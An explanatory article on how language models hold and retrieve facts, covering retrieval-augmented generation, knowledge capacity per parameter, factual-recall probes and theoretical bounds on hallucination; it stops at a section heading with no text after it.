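# The limits of AI knowledge systems: model size, retrieval and fixed training corpora

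## How language models store and look up knowledge

A large language model is a program that continues text. When a user asks it a question, it writes the answer piece by piece. The facts in that answer can come from numbers fixed inside the model during training or from documents that another program fetched and added to the model's input. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use both sources. Many complaints about their factual reliability (made-up answers, outdated answers, corrections that do not last) stem from how these two sources work and from their limits.

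### The parts

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens; "the" is a single token, while "cryptocurrency" is split into three. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (typically 4,096) that represents it. Tokens with similar meanings have similar lists. Many layers of arithmetic combine these lists, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model uses this process, called next-token prediction, both to write a sonnet and to name a chief executive.

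The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Training sets them by having the model predict each next token in passages from a training corpus, a very large collection of text. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them individually, because they help with prediction. For example, a model is better at predicting the word after "Dante was born in" if its weights link Dante to Florence. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without consulting a document. *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models* (Yadav, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a relational database, where a query returns the stored entry, whereas knowledge in a model is implicit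 and retrieving it depends on probabilities.

A language model's weights normally don't change after release. Its knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training corpus, but its knowledge of a given subject often ends earlier, at what researchers call the effective cutoff.

Anything newer has to come in through the context window, the text a model can consider at one time, including the question. Current models have large windows, but filling one takes a lot of computation because the standard design compares every token with every other. By Roitman's figures, a text of 8,000 tokens takes 64 million comparisons and a text of 128,000 tokens takes 16 billion. Pasting an encyclopedia into the window for every question is therefore impractical, so systems that use outside documents keep an index, a stored and searchable form of the collection. Usually the index holds one embedding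 for each short passage, and the system fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Fetching documents and placing them in the context window before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### Two routes to an answer

Joan Pike has run Orrin Pumps, an invented company, since 2015. A model's training corpus ends in December 2025. In March 2026 the board replaces Pike with Martin Doyle, the head of finance. In June someone asks the model who the company's chief executive is.

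Without documents the model has only its weights. The probability that it gives answer *a* to question *q* is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each one conditional on the question and on the tokens already written:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

If the model gives "Joan" a probability of 0.85 as the first token, and "Pike" 0.94 after "Joan", then the probability of "Joan Pike" is 0.85 × 0.94, or about 0.80. Doyle appeared occasionally in the corpus as head of finance and might get 0.01. The calculation does not take into account the state of the world in June. The 0.80 was justified in December, but by the end of March "Joan Pike" is the wrong answer, and the model still gives it the same probability. Adding today's date to the question may make the model hedge, but it cannot supply an appointment that the corpus does not contain.

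The other route brings in a document collection *D*:

$$P(a \mid q, D) = \sum_{d} P(a \mid q, d)\, P(d \mid q, D)$$

Here P(d|q,D) is the probability that the retriever, the search component, assigns to document *d*, and these probabilities add up to one. P(a|q,d) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* when given document *d*. This second term still depends on the model's weights, because the model uses them to process the document.

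Suppose the search returns the March 2026 press release that announced Doyle and a 2023 magazine profile of Pike. All the numbers are invented.

| Document | Share of the document | Probability of "Doyle" with it in context | Probability of "Pike" with it in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, 2026 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Magazine profile, 2023 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The sum for Doyle is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.548. The sum for Pike is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.41, and the remaining 0.042 goes to other answers. Retrieval has raised the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.55. A system that samples answers with these probabilities would still name Pike about two times in five. Nearly all of that error (0.38 of the 0.41) comes from the model reading an old article correctly.

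The result also depends on the shares, which measure how well a document fits the question, not necessarily how recent it is. A long article about "Joan Pike, chief executive of Orrin Pumps" could easily fit better than a terse press release. If the two shares were swapped, Doyle would fall to 0.37 and Pike would rise to 0.59. With these numbers, the press release needs a share of just over 52% for Doyle to rank above Pike.

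The sum describes a system that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. It calculated the probability of an answer separately for each of the top few documents and then added up the results. Most deployed systems are simpler. According to Manning's *Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge tasks*, the version of RAG that most developers know retrieves a few documents and inserts them into the prompt. The prompts in *R$^3$AG* (2026), a paper on choosing between retrievers, show that the two routes differ little in practice. One prompt tells the model to answer from its own knowledge, while the other puts five documents before the question and tells the model to answer from them.

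When all the documents go into one input, there are no separate shares to add up. The retriever decides which documents are included, and the model reads them together to produce P(a|q,d₁,…,d₅). *Beyond Independent Passages* (2025) describes the advantage as the ability to reason across several passages. A model with both texts in its context can use the dates to identify the press release as more recent and put nearly all its probability on Doyle. A model given only the profile has little basis for discounting it. Such a disagreement, whether between two fetched texts or between a fetched text and parametric knowledge, is called a knowledge conflict, and experiments are needed to show how well models handle it. When the model reads everything together, nobody can work out by hand how much each document counted. The sum is therefore an idealisation, but it remains useful because a RAG system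 can fail in the search or in the reading, and the formula has one term for each.

### Four failures

A wrong answer about Orrin Pumps can have several causes, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

The fact may never have been in the weights. If Orrin is a small firm and the corpus mentions its chief executive twice, in passing, the name is a long-tail fact, and training may leave no usable trace of it. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, point out that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact. Doyle's appointment is missing because it happened after the training cutoff. In both cases the model does not know the answer and should abstain.

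Often the model does not decline to answer. Next-token prediction gives every token a probability even if the weights hold nothing about Orrin Pumps, so some name will be the most probable, and the model may write that the chief executive is Robert Hale. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. (The term also covers statements that contradict a document in the context.) Roberts and colleagues found that their own model produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure. An example from Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, helps show how this happens. They had BERT, an early Google model, complete a sentence about the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. BERT gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, followed closely by Naples and then by Milan and Bologna.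 It had learned what kind of answer fits the sentence but had very little information about which one was right.

"Joan Pike" is a different sort of error, a stale answer. It was true for more than ten years, the corpus supported it, and a user who checks it against an old web page will find it confirmed. Roberts and colleagues found a real case among 150 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong. Asked who is secretary of state for Northern Ireland, their model named James Brokenshire, but the answer key had his successor, Karen Bradley. They counted this among 17 questions in the sample that nobody could answer without more context, such as when the question was asked. Retrieval can also produce stale answers, as it does with the magazine profile in the worked sum.

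The last failure appears only after someone tries to correct the model. Suppose an engineer changes a few weights so that the model names Martin Doyle as Orrin's chief executive, a procedure known as knowledge editing. The appointment also changes other facts, such as who heads the finance department and where Orrin's chief executive went to university. The edited model may name Doyle when asked who the chief executive is, but answer related questions as if it were still Pike. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, used 5,000 edits to test whether such related facts were updated too. The editing methods they tried usually changed the target fact but often missed what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the context worked better, though far from perfectly. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), reports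 that weight-editing methods score below 50% on that test. Document collections have a similar problem when someone corrects the leadership page but forgets the organisation chart.

These errors can look much the same. The model states both "Robert Hale" and "Joan Pike" confidently, and both are wrong. Only someone who knows what the corpus contained, or what was true in 2025, can tell which name the model made up and which is out of date.

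### Origins, 2019–2020

Question answering by computer is much older than language models. Jurafsky and Martin's *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) mentions a system from 1961 that answered questions about baseball statistics. The two routes described above took their present form in three papers from 2019 and 2020. The models in those papers are very small by current standards and their scores are outdated, but later researchers adopted their questions and much of their vocabulary.

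Petroni and colleagues tested whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a structured store of facts such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They turned facts into sentences with a blank and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. The larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, did this for 32.3% of some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. A conventional system that extracted facts from text, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. Both scores are a little less impressive than they look, because always giving the most common answer for each type of fact scored 22.0%. BERT did far better on facts where each subject has exactly one answer and each answer one subject, as with capitals (74.5%), than on facts where a subject can have many answers and an answer many subjects (24.3%). Petroni and colleagues caution that BERT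 may only have learned which words occur together. They also treat the scores as a lower bound, because they tested each fact with only one wording, and a model that fails on one phrasing may succeed on another.

Roberts and colleagues gave several sizes of Google's T5 model whole questions instead of blanks to fill in. They compared the task to a closed-book exam because the model had to answer from memory. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion. They acknowledged that the model invented answers and could not show where an answer came from, and that there was no way to explicitly update or remove a fact.

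Lewis and colleagues addressed these drawbacks with the design that gave RAG its name. They combined a 400-million-parameter generator with an index of 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages, and called the generator's weights the parametric memory and the index the non-parametric memory. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system scored 44.5%, against 36.6% for an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that retrieved no documents. The system also used knowledge stored in the generator's weights, giving the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it.

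They also tested the Orrin Pumps case with real officeholders. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and built an index from Wikipedia as it stood on each date. They then asked the same model, with its weights unchanged, questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using each index in turn. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When they scored the answers against the leaders of the other year, accuracy fell to 12% with the 2018 index and 4% with the 2016 index. The test was small and used a single question template, and the model got about three in ten answers wrong even when the index came from the right year.

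## How many facts fit in a model's weights

Roberts and colleagues found that larger models answer more quiz questions from memory, but quiz scores do not measure how much a model has stored. Nobody knows how many facts the training corpus contained, and some answers are easy to guess. To measure capacity, researchers train models on invented facts, so they know exactly how much there was to learn.

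Researchers measure the knowledge stored in a model's weights in bits. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely possibilities, so a fact with *n* equally likely values takes log₂ *n* bits. If a university is equally likely to have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, its founding year has 526 possible values and takes about 9 bits.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models only on short biographies of up to 20 million made-up people. A program drew each person's details at random, including a birth date from 67,200 possibilities, a university from 300 and an employer from 263. Each person's details held about 48 bits of information, not counting the name. After training, they used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters.

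Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many sizes and shapes stored close to 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each had appeared 100 times. Any sentence that states the fact counts as an appearance, so a single pass through a web corpus might include thousands of appearances for a capital city and two for the head of Orrin Pumps. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

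In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They defined memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the model to compress a text. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

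The two figures measure different things. A model trained on the biographies must also learn English and connect a birth date to its owner in any of 50 sentence templates, but only the facts count towards the total. With random tokens, everything the model retains counts, including fragments that no question could elicit. So 3.6 bits per parameter is closer to the raw capacity of the weights, and 2 is closer to the amount of factual knowledge they can hold when the model has seen each fact many times in training. The two teams also used different models and estimation methods, so the difference of 1.6 bits doesn't measure the capacity used to learn English.

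A newer experiment, reported in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, seems at first to overturn both results. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest transformer, the standard design for language models, that could memorise a set of random facts without error. They tested 11 sets, ranging from 45 to 49,920 facts, showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had. The width the model needed (the length of its embeddings) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For the largest set, a single layer with 4,617 parameters was enough.

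That count leaves out the embedding table, which had a row for every entity in the data and held 99% of the parameters. With the table included, the six largest sets came to between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more than earlier estimates imply, but these totals do little to support that, and their largest model had only about 320,000 parameters.

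### A trillion-parameter budget

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters can hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. That is enough for about 222 billion founding years at 9 bits each, far more than there are institutions.

Real training leaves much less room for facts. The same weights also hold grammar, vocabulary and skills such as arithmetic and following instructions. A founding year is useless unless the model also stores which institution it belongs to, and that takes more bits. Few facts appear 1,000 times in the training data, and when facts appear only 100 times, the model can store half as much.

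The rest of the training corpus also takes up space in the model's weights. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk text, the model's capacity fell by a factor of 20 for biographies that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for those that appeared 1,000 times. Putting the same marker in front of every biography, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

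Basareh and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. They suspect that longer training would lower the number, since recall in that study was still improving when the measurements stopped.

### What real models recall

Experiments with invented facts show what weights can hold under good conditions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested what released models do hold by asking 201 of them 1,400 factual questions. (This is Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) The questions cover facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year a minor museum opened or the field and one publication of a little-known computer scientist. A model that doesn't have such a fact in its weights has to guess.

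Li used six "landmark" models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it and the third does not. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answered. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores, and a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer.

To relate scores to size, Li used 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, so that anyone can count the parameters. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy *A* followed a straight line in the logarithm of size *N*:

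$$A = 0.159 \, \log_{10} N + \text{constant}$$

Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, and this trend accounted for 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91).

| Tier | Landmark that answers these questions | Gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
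| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Extra size adds little in the first tier, because nearly every model can recall those facts, or in the last two, because even the largest open-weight models miss most of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% of the sixth tier correctly when it replied without reasoning first. Its weights could in theory store hundreds of billions of founding years, so storage space alone cannot explain what it misses.

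Many recent models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many alternative blocks. Each token passes through only a few of them, so the number of parameters it uses (the active size) is much smaller than the total. Among the 41 such models in Li's set, total size predicted accuracy better than active size, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that the active sizes lie close together, which lowers their R², and that the two fits differ much less in how well they predict a model's size. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments give firmer support to Li's conclusion that total size matters more. Their models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time but lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity.

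Li also found no clear evidence that newer models store more facts than older models of the same size. Among models of equal size, scores on Li's questions rose by 0.13 points a month across 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. The 95% interval was −0.04 to 0.33, so the rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By comparison, scores on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test made up of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at equal size. Sturb and LawrenceC tested the first version of Li's result in several ways, such as allowing for differences between developers, and it held each time.

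### How far to trust the probes

Li also uses the line in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. These estimates are crude, with a 90% band that extends about 3.2-fold in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates above a trillion parameters are even more uncertain because few open-weight models are that large.

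The choice of scoring rule matters even more. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and they flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. After they fixed both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version, which supplies the results above, removes 89 faulty questions and the penalty for wrong answers.

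Li filtered the questions in ways that affect what the scores mean. Li removed questions that a rule could answer, questions about people with common names, and questions about machine learning researchers, whose work is common in training corpora. Li also dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a larger landmark model missed them while a smaller one got them right. This pattern often means a question is ambiguous, but removing these questions also makes accuracy look more closely tied to model size than it may be. Li also corrected some answers in the answer key, which moved five questions from the hardest tier to the fifth because models had been answering them correctly.

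Refusals also complicate the size estimates. On the fifth tier, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%. The newer model's overall score was 21.5 points lower. It may store just as many facts but answer fewer questions, so Li treats the size estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

Future scores may be less informative, because a model trained on the test material could score well without knowing more about anything else. Li writes in one place that the questions are public and in another that they should stay private. AIMS's *IKP*, a catalogue entry at Stanford, lists the individual responses as released.

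### Why rare facts go first

When a fact appears thousands of times in the training corpus, training makes thousands of small adjustments to the weights, all in the same direction. If a fact appears only twice, billions of later adjustments for other text partly undo the two it produced. A larger model can keep more of these weakly stored facts distinct. The frequency of facts in web text falls steeply, from a few that are very common to a great many that are very rare, so each increase in size lets a model retain somewhat rarer facts.

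Whether a model knows a fact depends on how often the corpus states it, which can differ greatly from how famous its subject is. Li compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about when they were founded. For obscure ones, models got the name right 30% of the time and the year 26%. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. People who mention a famous bridge seldom add the year it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, and much worse on those of towns. Li's explanation is that a town's founding date tends to appear in one paragraph of its history, while people mention the town for its weather, sports teams and trains.

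The same pattern holds for researchers. Citation counts explained only about a third of the variation in whether models recognised a computer scientist. Models recognised scientists far more often when their names were attached to a widely used tool, because tutorials and documentation repeat those names. At most 15% of the models recognised any one scientist in the sample with fewer than 50 citations.

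Orrin Pumps does poorly on all of these measures. A model ten times larger would be more likely to retain "Joan Pike", but two more articles naming her might help as much.

### Stored but out of reach

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it. The best-known case is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned models on invented statements of the form "A is B", and the models could not then supply A when given B. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

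Next-token prediction largely explains why a model may learn a fact in one direction but not the other. Training on the sentence "The chief executive of Orrin Pumps is Joan Pike" makes "Joan Pike" more probable after the company's name, but it doesn't directly make "Orrin Pumps" more probable after hers. If the corpus always puts the company first, the model may give no useful answer when asked which company Pike runs.

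Wording also affects whether a model can answer questions about the facts it stores. In earlier experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a single fixed text about each person, then taught them to answer questions about half of the people. The models could recite the texts for the other half but mostly failed questions about them. Training on several differently worded biographies per person largely solved the problem, which is why varied restatements matter when engineers add new facts to a model. Capacity measurements do not detect this failure. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter even when each biography had only one wording.

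Basareh and colleagues recently found that transformers need less width to memorise symmetric relations, such as "is a sibling of", than unrelated facts. But their training data stated every such pair in both directions, so the models never had to infer one direction from the other.

Li's comparison of 30 models with and without a reasoning step before the answer is more telling. Reasoning cannot add facts to the weights, so any gain must come from better access, luckier guesses or fewer refusals. The average gain was only 2.3 points, and it disappeared in the hardest tier. A few models gained much more, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from 16.5% to 46.4% on the sixth tier. That model, at least, seems to hold a good deal of knowledge that it does not recall when it answers without reasoning.

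### Does falling loss mean more facts?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

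Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the geometric mean probability that a model assigns to the correct token rises by about 17% a year.

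This is only weak evidence about rare facts. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, which presumably contains few founding years, and even in ordinary prose they would hardly affect the average loss. If a test text of a million tokens contained 100 obscure founding years, learning all of them would save a model 900 bits and lower its loss by about 0.0006. That is less than half a percent of one year's fall at the new rate. A model could therefore get much better at prediction without learning any of them.

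The choice of code may matter less than it seems. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied how the capability of open-weight models relates to their loss and got similar results with code and web text, though common words and phrases dominate web text too.

gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration came from OpenAI catching up, partly with larger training runs, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If the models grew, they should also know more rare facts. Li's scores fit that account. GPT-4.1 scored 77.2%, the later GPT-5.4 fell to 72.3%, and GPT-5.5, which was out by April 2026, reached 82.6%. Li interprets the last jump as a real increase in size, though changes in how often the models refuse could explain some of it.

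If the improvement came mainly from better data or methods, Li's flat time trend gives little reason to expect more facts per parameter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with recipes and corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They measured this mostly with fairly easy multiple-choice questions, so their result doesn't show whether the same gains apply to rare facts.

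Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effects of later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. They scored 65.4% and 76.9% on Li's questions, a gap that would correspond to a fivefold difference in model size on Li's line.

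### Large stores or small reasoners

If facts take up space that better training cannot shrink, developers have to decide how many of them a model should carry. Some would keep very few. In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability and looks things up when needed.

Li's figures are good evidence for this view, although Li does not argue for it. Over a year of releases, models of a given size gained about 24 points on GPQA Diamond but less than 2 on rare facts. Small models are catching up in reasoning, and they can retrieve facts. Gaining another 16 points on rare facts by storing them in the weights takes a model ten times the size, and facts stored there go out of date. One commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's analysis doubted that training on the very long tail would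 be as worthwhile as putting the effort into synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

One argument for storing many facts in a model's weights is that removing them might also weaken its abilities. This follows from Pachocki's view that most techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. A model also needs some knowledge to recognize when it doesn't know something, choose search terms and judge whether a result is plausible. When a search fails, the model can only fall back on its weights, as Lewis and colleagues' system sometimes had to.

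A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. If the total number of weights determines how much the model can store, and the number used per token determines how much computation each token takes, a developer can add storage without slowing the model in proportion. All the weights still have to fit in memory, which rules out phones and most laptops.

The disagreement is about how much a model must know before it can reason and search well. There is fairly strong evidence that reasoning can improve while the amount of stored knowledge stays the same. Lorica reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with much of the gain due to reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with equal loss improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole. But o3's loss was no worse than GPT-4o's, and Ivanov held loss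 constant, so neither comparison tests what happens when a developer deliberately makes a model that stores little knowledge.

The best models correctly answer at most 28% of the questions in Li's seventh tier, which covers the rarest facts, and some of those answers are probably lucky guesses. A model of any current size has to look such facts up or reply that it can't answer.

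## Why language models state falsehoods

A language model often makes up an answer when it has not stored a fact, although it could reply that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

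Training corpora contain errors, and models repeat some of them. But a model can also learn to state falsehoods from a corpus without errors, mainly because training it to predict text makes it produce plausible statements about things it has no information on. The tests that developers use afterwards give them little reason to correct this.

### Facts with no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a model makes false statements about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays and the names of most chief executives are also arbitrary. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to a pair it has never seen.

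The bound applies to models that are well calibrated. Forecasters are calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapted the idea to models that write text. If a calibrated model gives each statement in a group a probability of one in a million, those statements also have, on average, a probability of one in a million in real text. Training pushes models towards calibration, because if a model's probabilities for a group of statements were all too low, raising them would reduce its loss.

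The bound also depends on the once-only share, the fraction of training statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the corpus. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how much is missing from the corpus. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a species the birdwatcher hasn't seen before.

With a probability of at least 99%, and for any design of model or training method,

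$$\text{rate of false output} \ge \text{once-only share} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{false statements}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and the fraction compares the number of possible true statements of this kind with the number of possible false ones. The proof assumes that the corpus is a random sample from an unchanging world, that it contains no errors and at most one arbitrary fact per document, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. The proof also assumes that every statement missing from the corpus is equally likely to be true. This assumption fails if, for example, people eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala show how to relax it.

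Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. It states the birthdays of 20 million people once each and those of 2 million better-known people 40 times each. Birthdays stated only once account for 20% of the statements, so about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source would be about someone whose birthday is not in the corpus.

If a model writes about people whose birthdays are missing from its corpus as often as real text does, it has to guess the dates. About 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong, so about 20% of its birthday statements will be false. If it instead repeats only the birthdays in its corpus, it will make no errors, but it will give 100% of its probability to statements that make up only 80% of real text. This 20-point miscalibration reduces the bound to zero.

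The 20% is a share of statements, not people. In this corpus, 20 million of the 22 million people (91%) appear only once. If 20% of the people appeared once and the rest ten times each, 2.4% of statements would be about people who appear only once.

For birthdays, the 2024 formula actually guarantees nothing. There are 364 false dates for every true one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero. The formula suits lunches or citations, where the possible falsehoods outnumber the truths by a vastly greater factor. Kalai and colleagues later proved a tighter version, which also allows for questions and for "I don't know" as a valid reply. With *N* training examples, a once-only share of *s* and a miscalibration of δ, it is

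$$\text{rate of false output} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For the 100 million statements above, this gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%, minus any miscalibration. A simple method that memorises every birthday in the corpus and guesses the rest has an error rate of about 20%, so the bound cannot be raised much.

The theory explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the corpus. It explains less well why models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles. Publishers, libraries and writers list most works repeatedly, so the share that appears only once in the corpus should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models store less about facts they have seen less often. The bound covers only errors that come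 from missing information, but models also lose facts that the corpus repeats.

### Writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of error by comparing generation with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half the statements in their imagined test are valid ones drawn from real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. If there are |E| possible errors, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and otherwise rejects it. With |V| valid statements,

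$$\text{rate of errors in writing} \ge 2 \times \text{rate of errors in judging} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of real text. It is small in a calibrated model.

The factor of two appears in both kinds of error the judge can make. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model must write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The statement appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half the test. The judge can also reject true statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model also gives about 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Few of these are true and each gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the 20%, twice the share of the test that the judge wrongly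 rejected, must go to falsehoods.

No judge can do better than a coin toss on birthdays missing from the corpus. If those birthdays make up 20% of the test, the judge gets about 10% of the test wrong, and doubling that gives the same 20% as before.

The inequality means that anything that makes statements hard to judge also causes errors in writing. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so modern models seldom misspell words. Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to the task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should continue with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for each and must be wrong at least half the time across the two.

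Tokens cause a similar problem for current models. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it reads as four tokens instead of eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. Kalai and colleagues also attribute false statements to errors in the corpus, questions unlike anything in it, and problems too hard to compute, such as breaking a cipher.

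These results apply to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on a large corpus. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only what it could look up in a question-and-answer database or work out with a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". It would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but that wouldn't matter to its users. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this loss of calibration as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. But poor calibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors, since an overconfident model would also be poorly calibrated.

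### Why guessing survives later training

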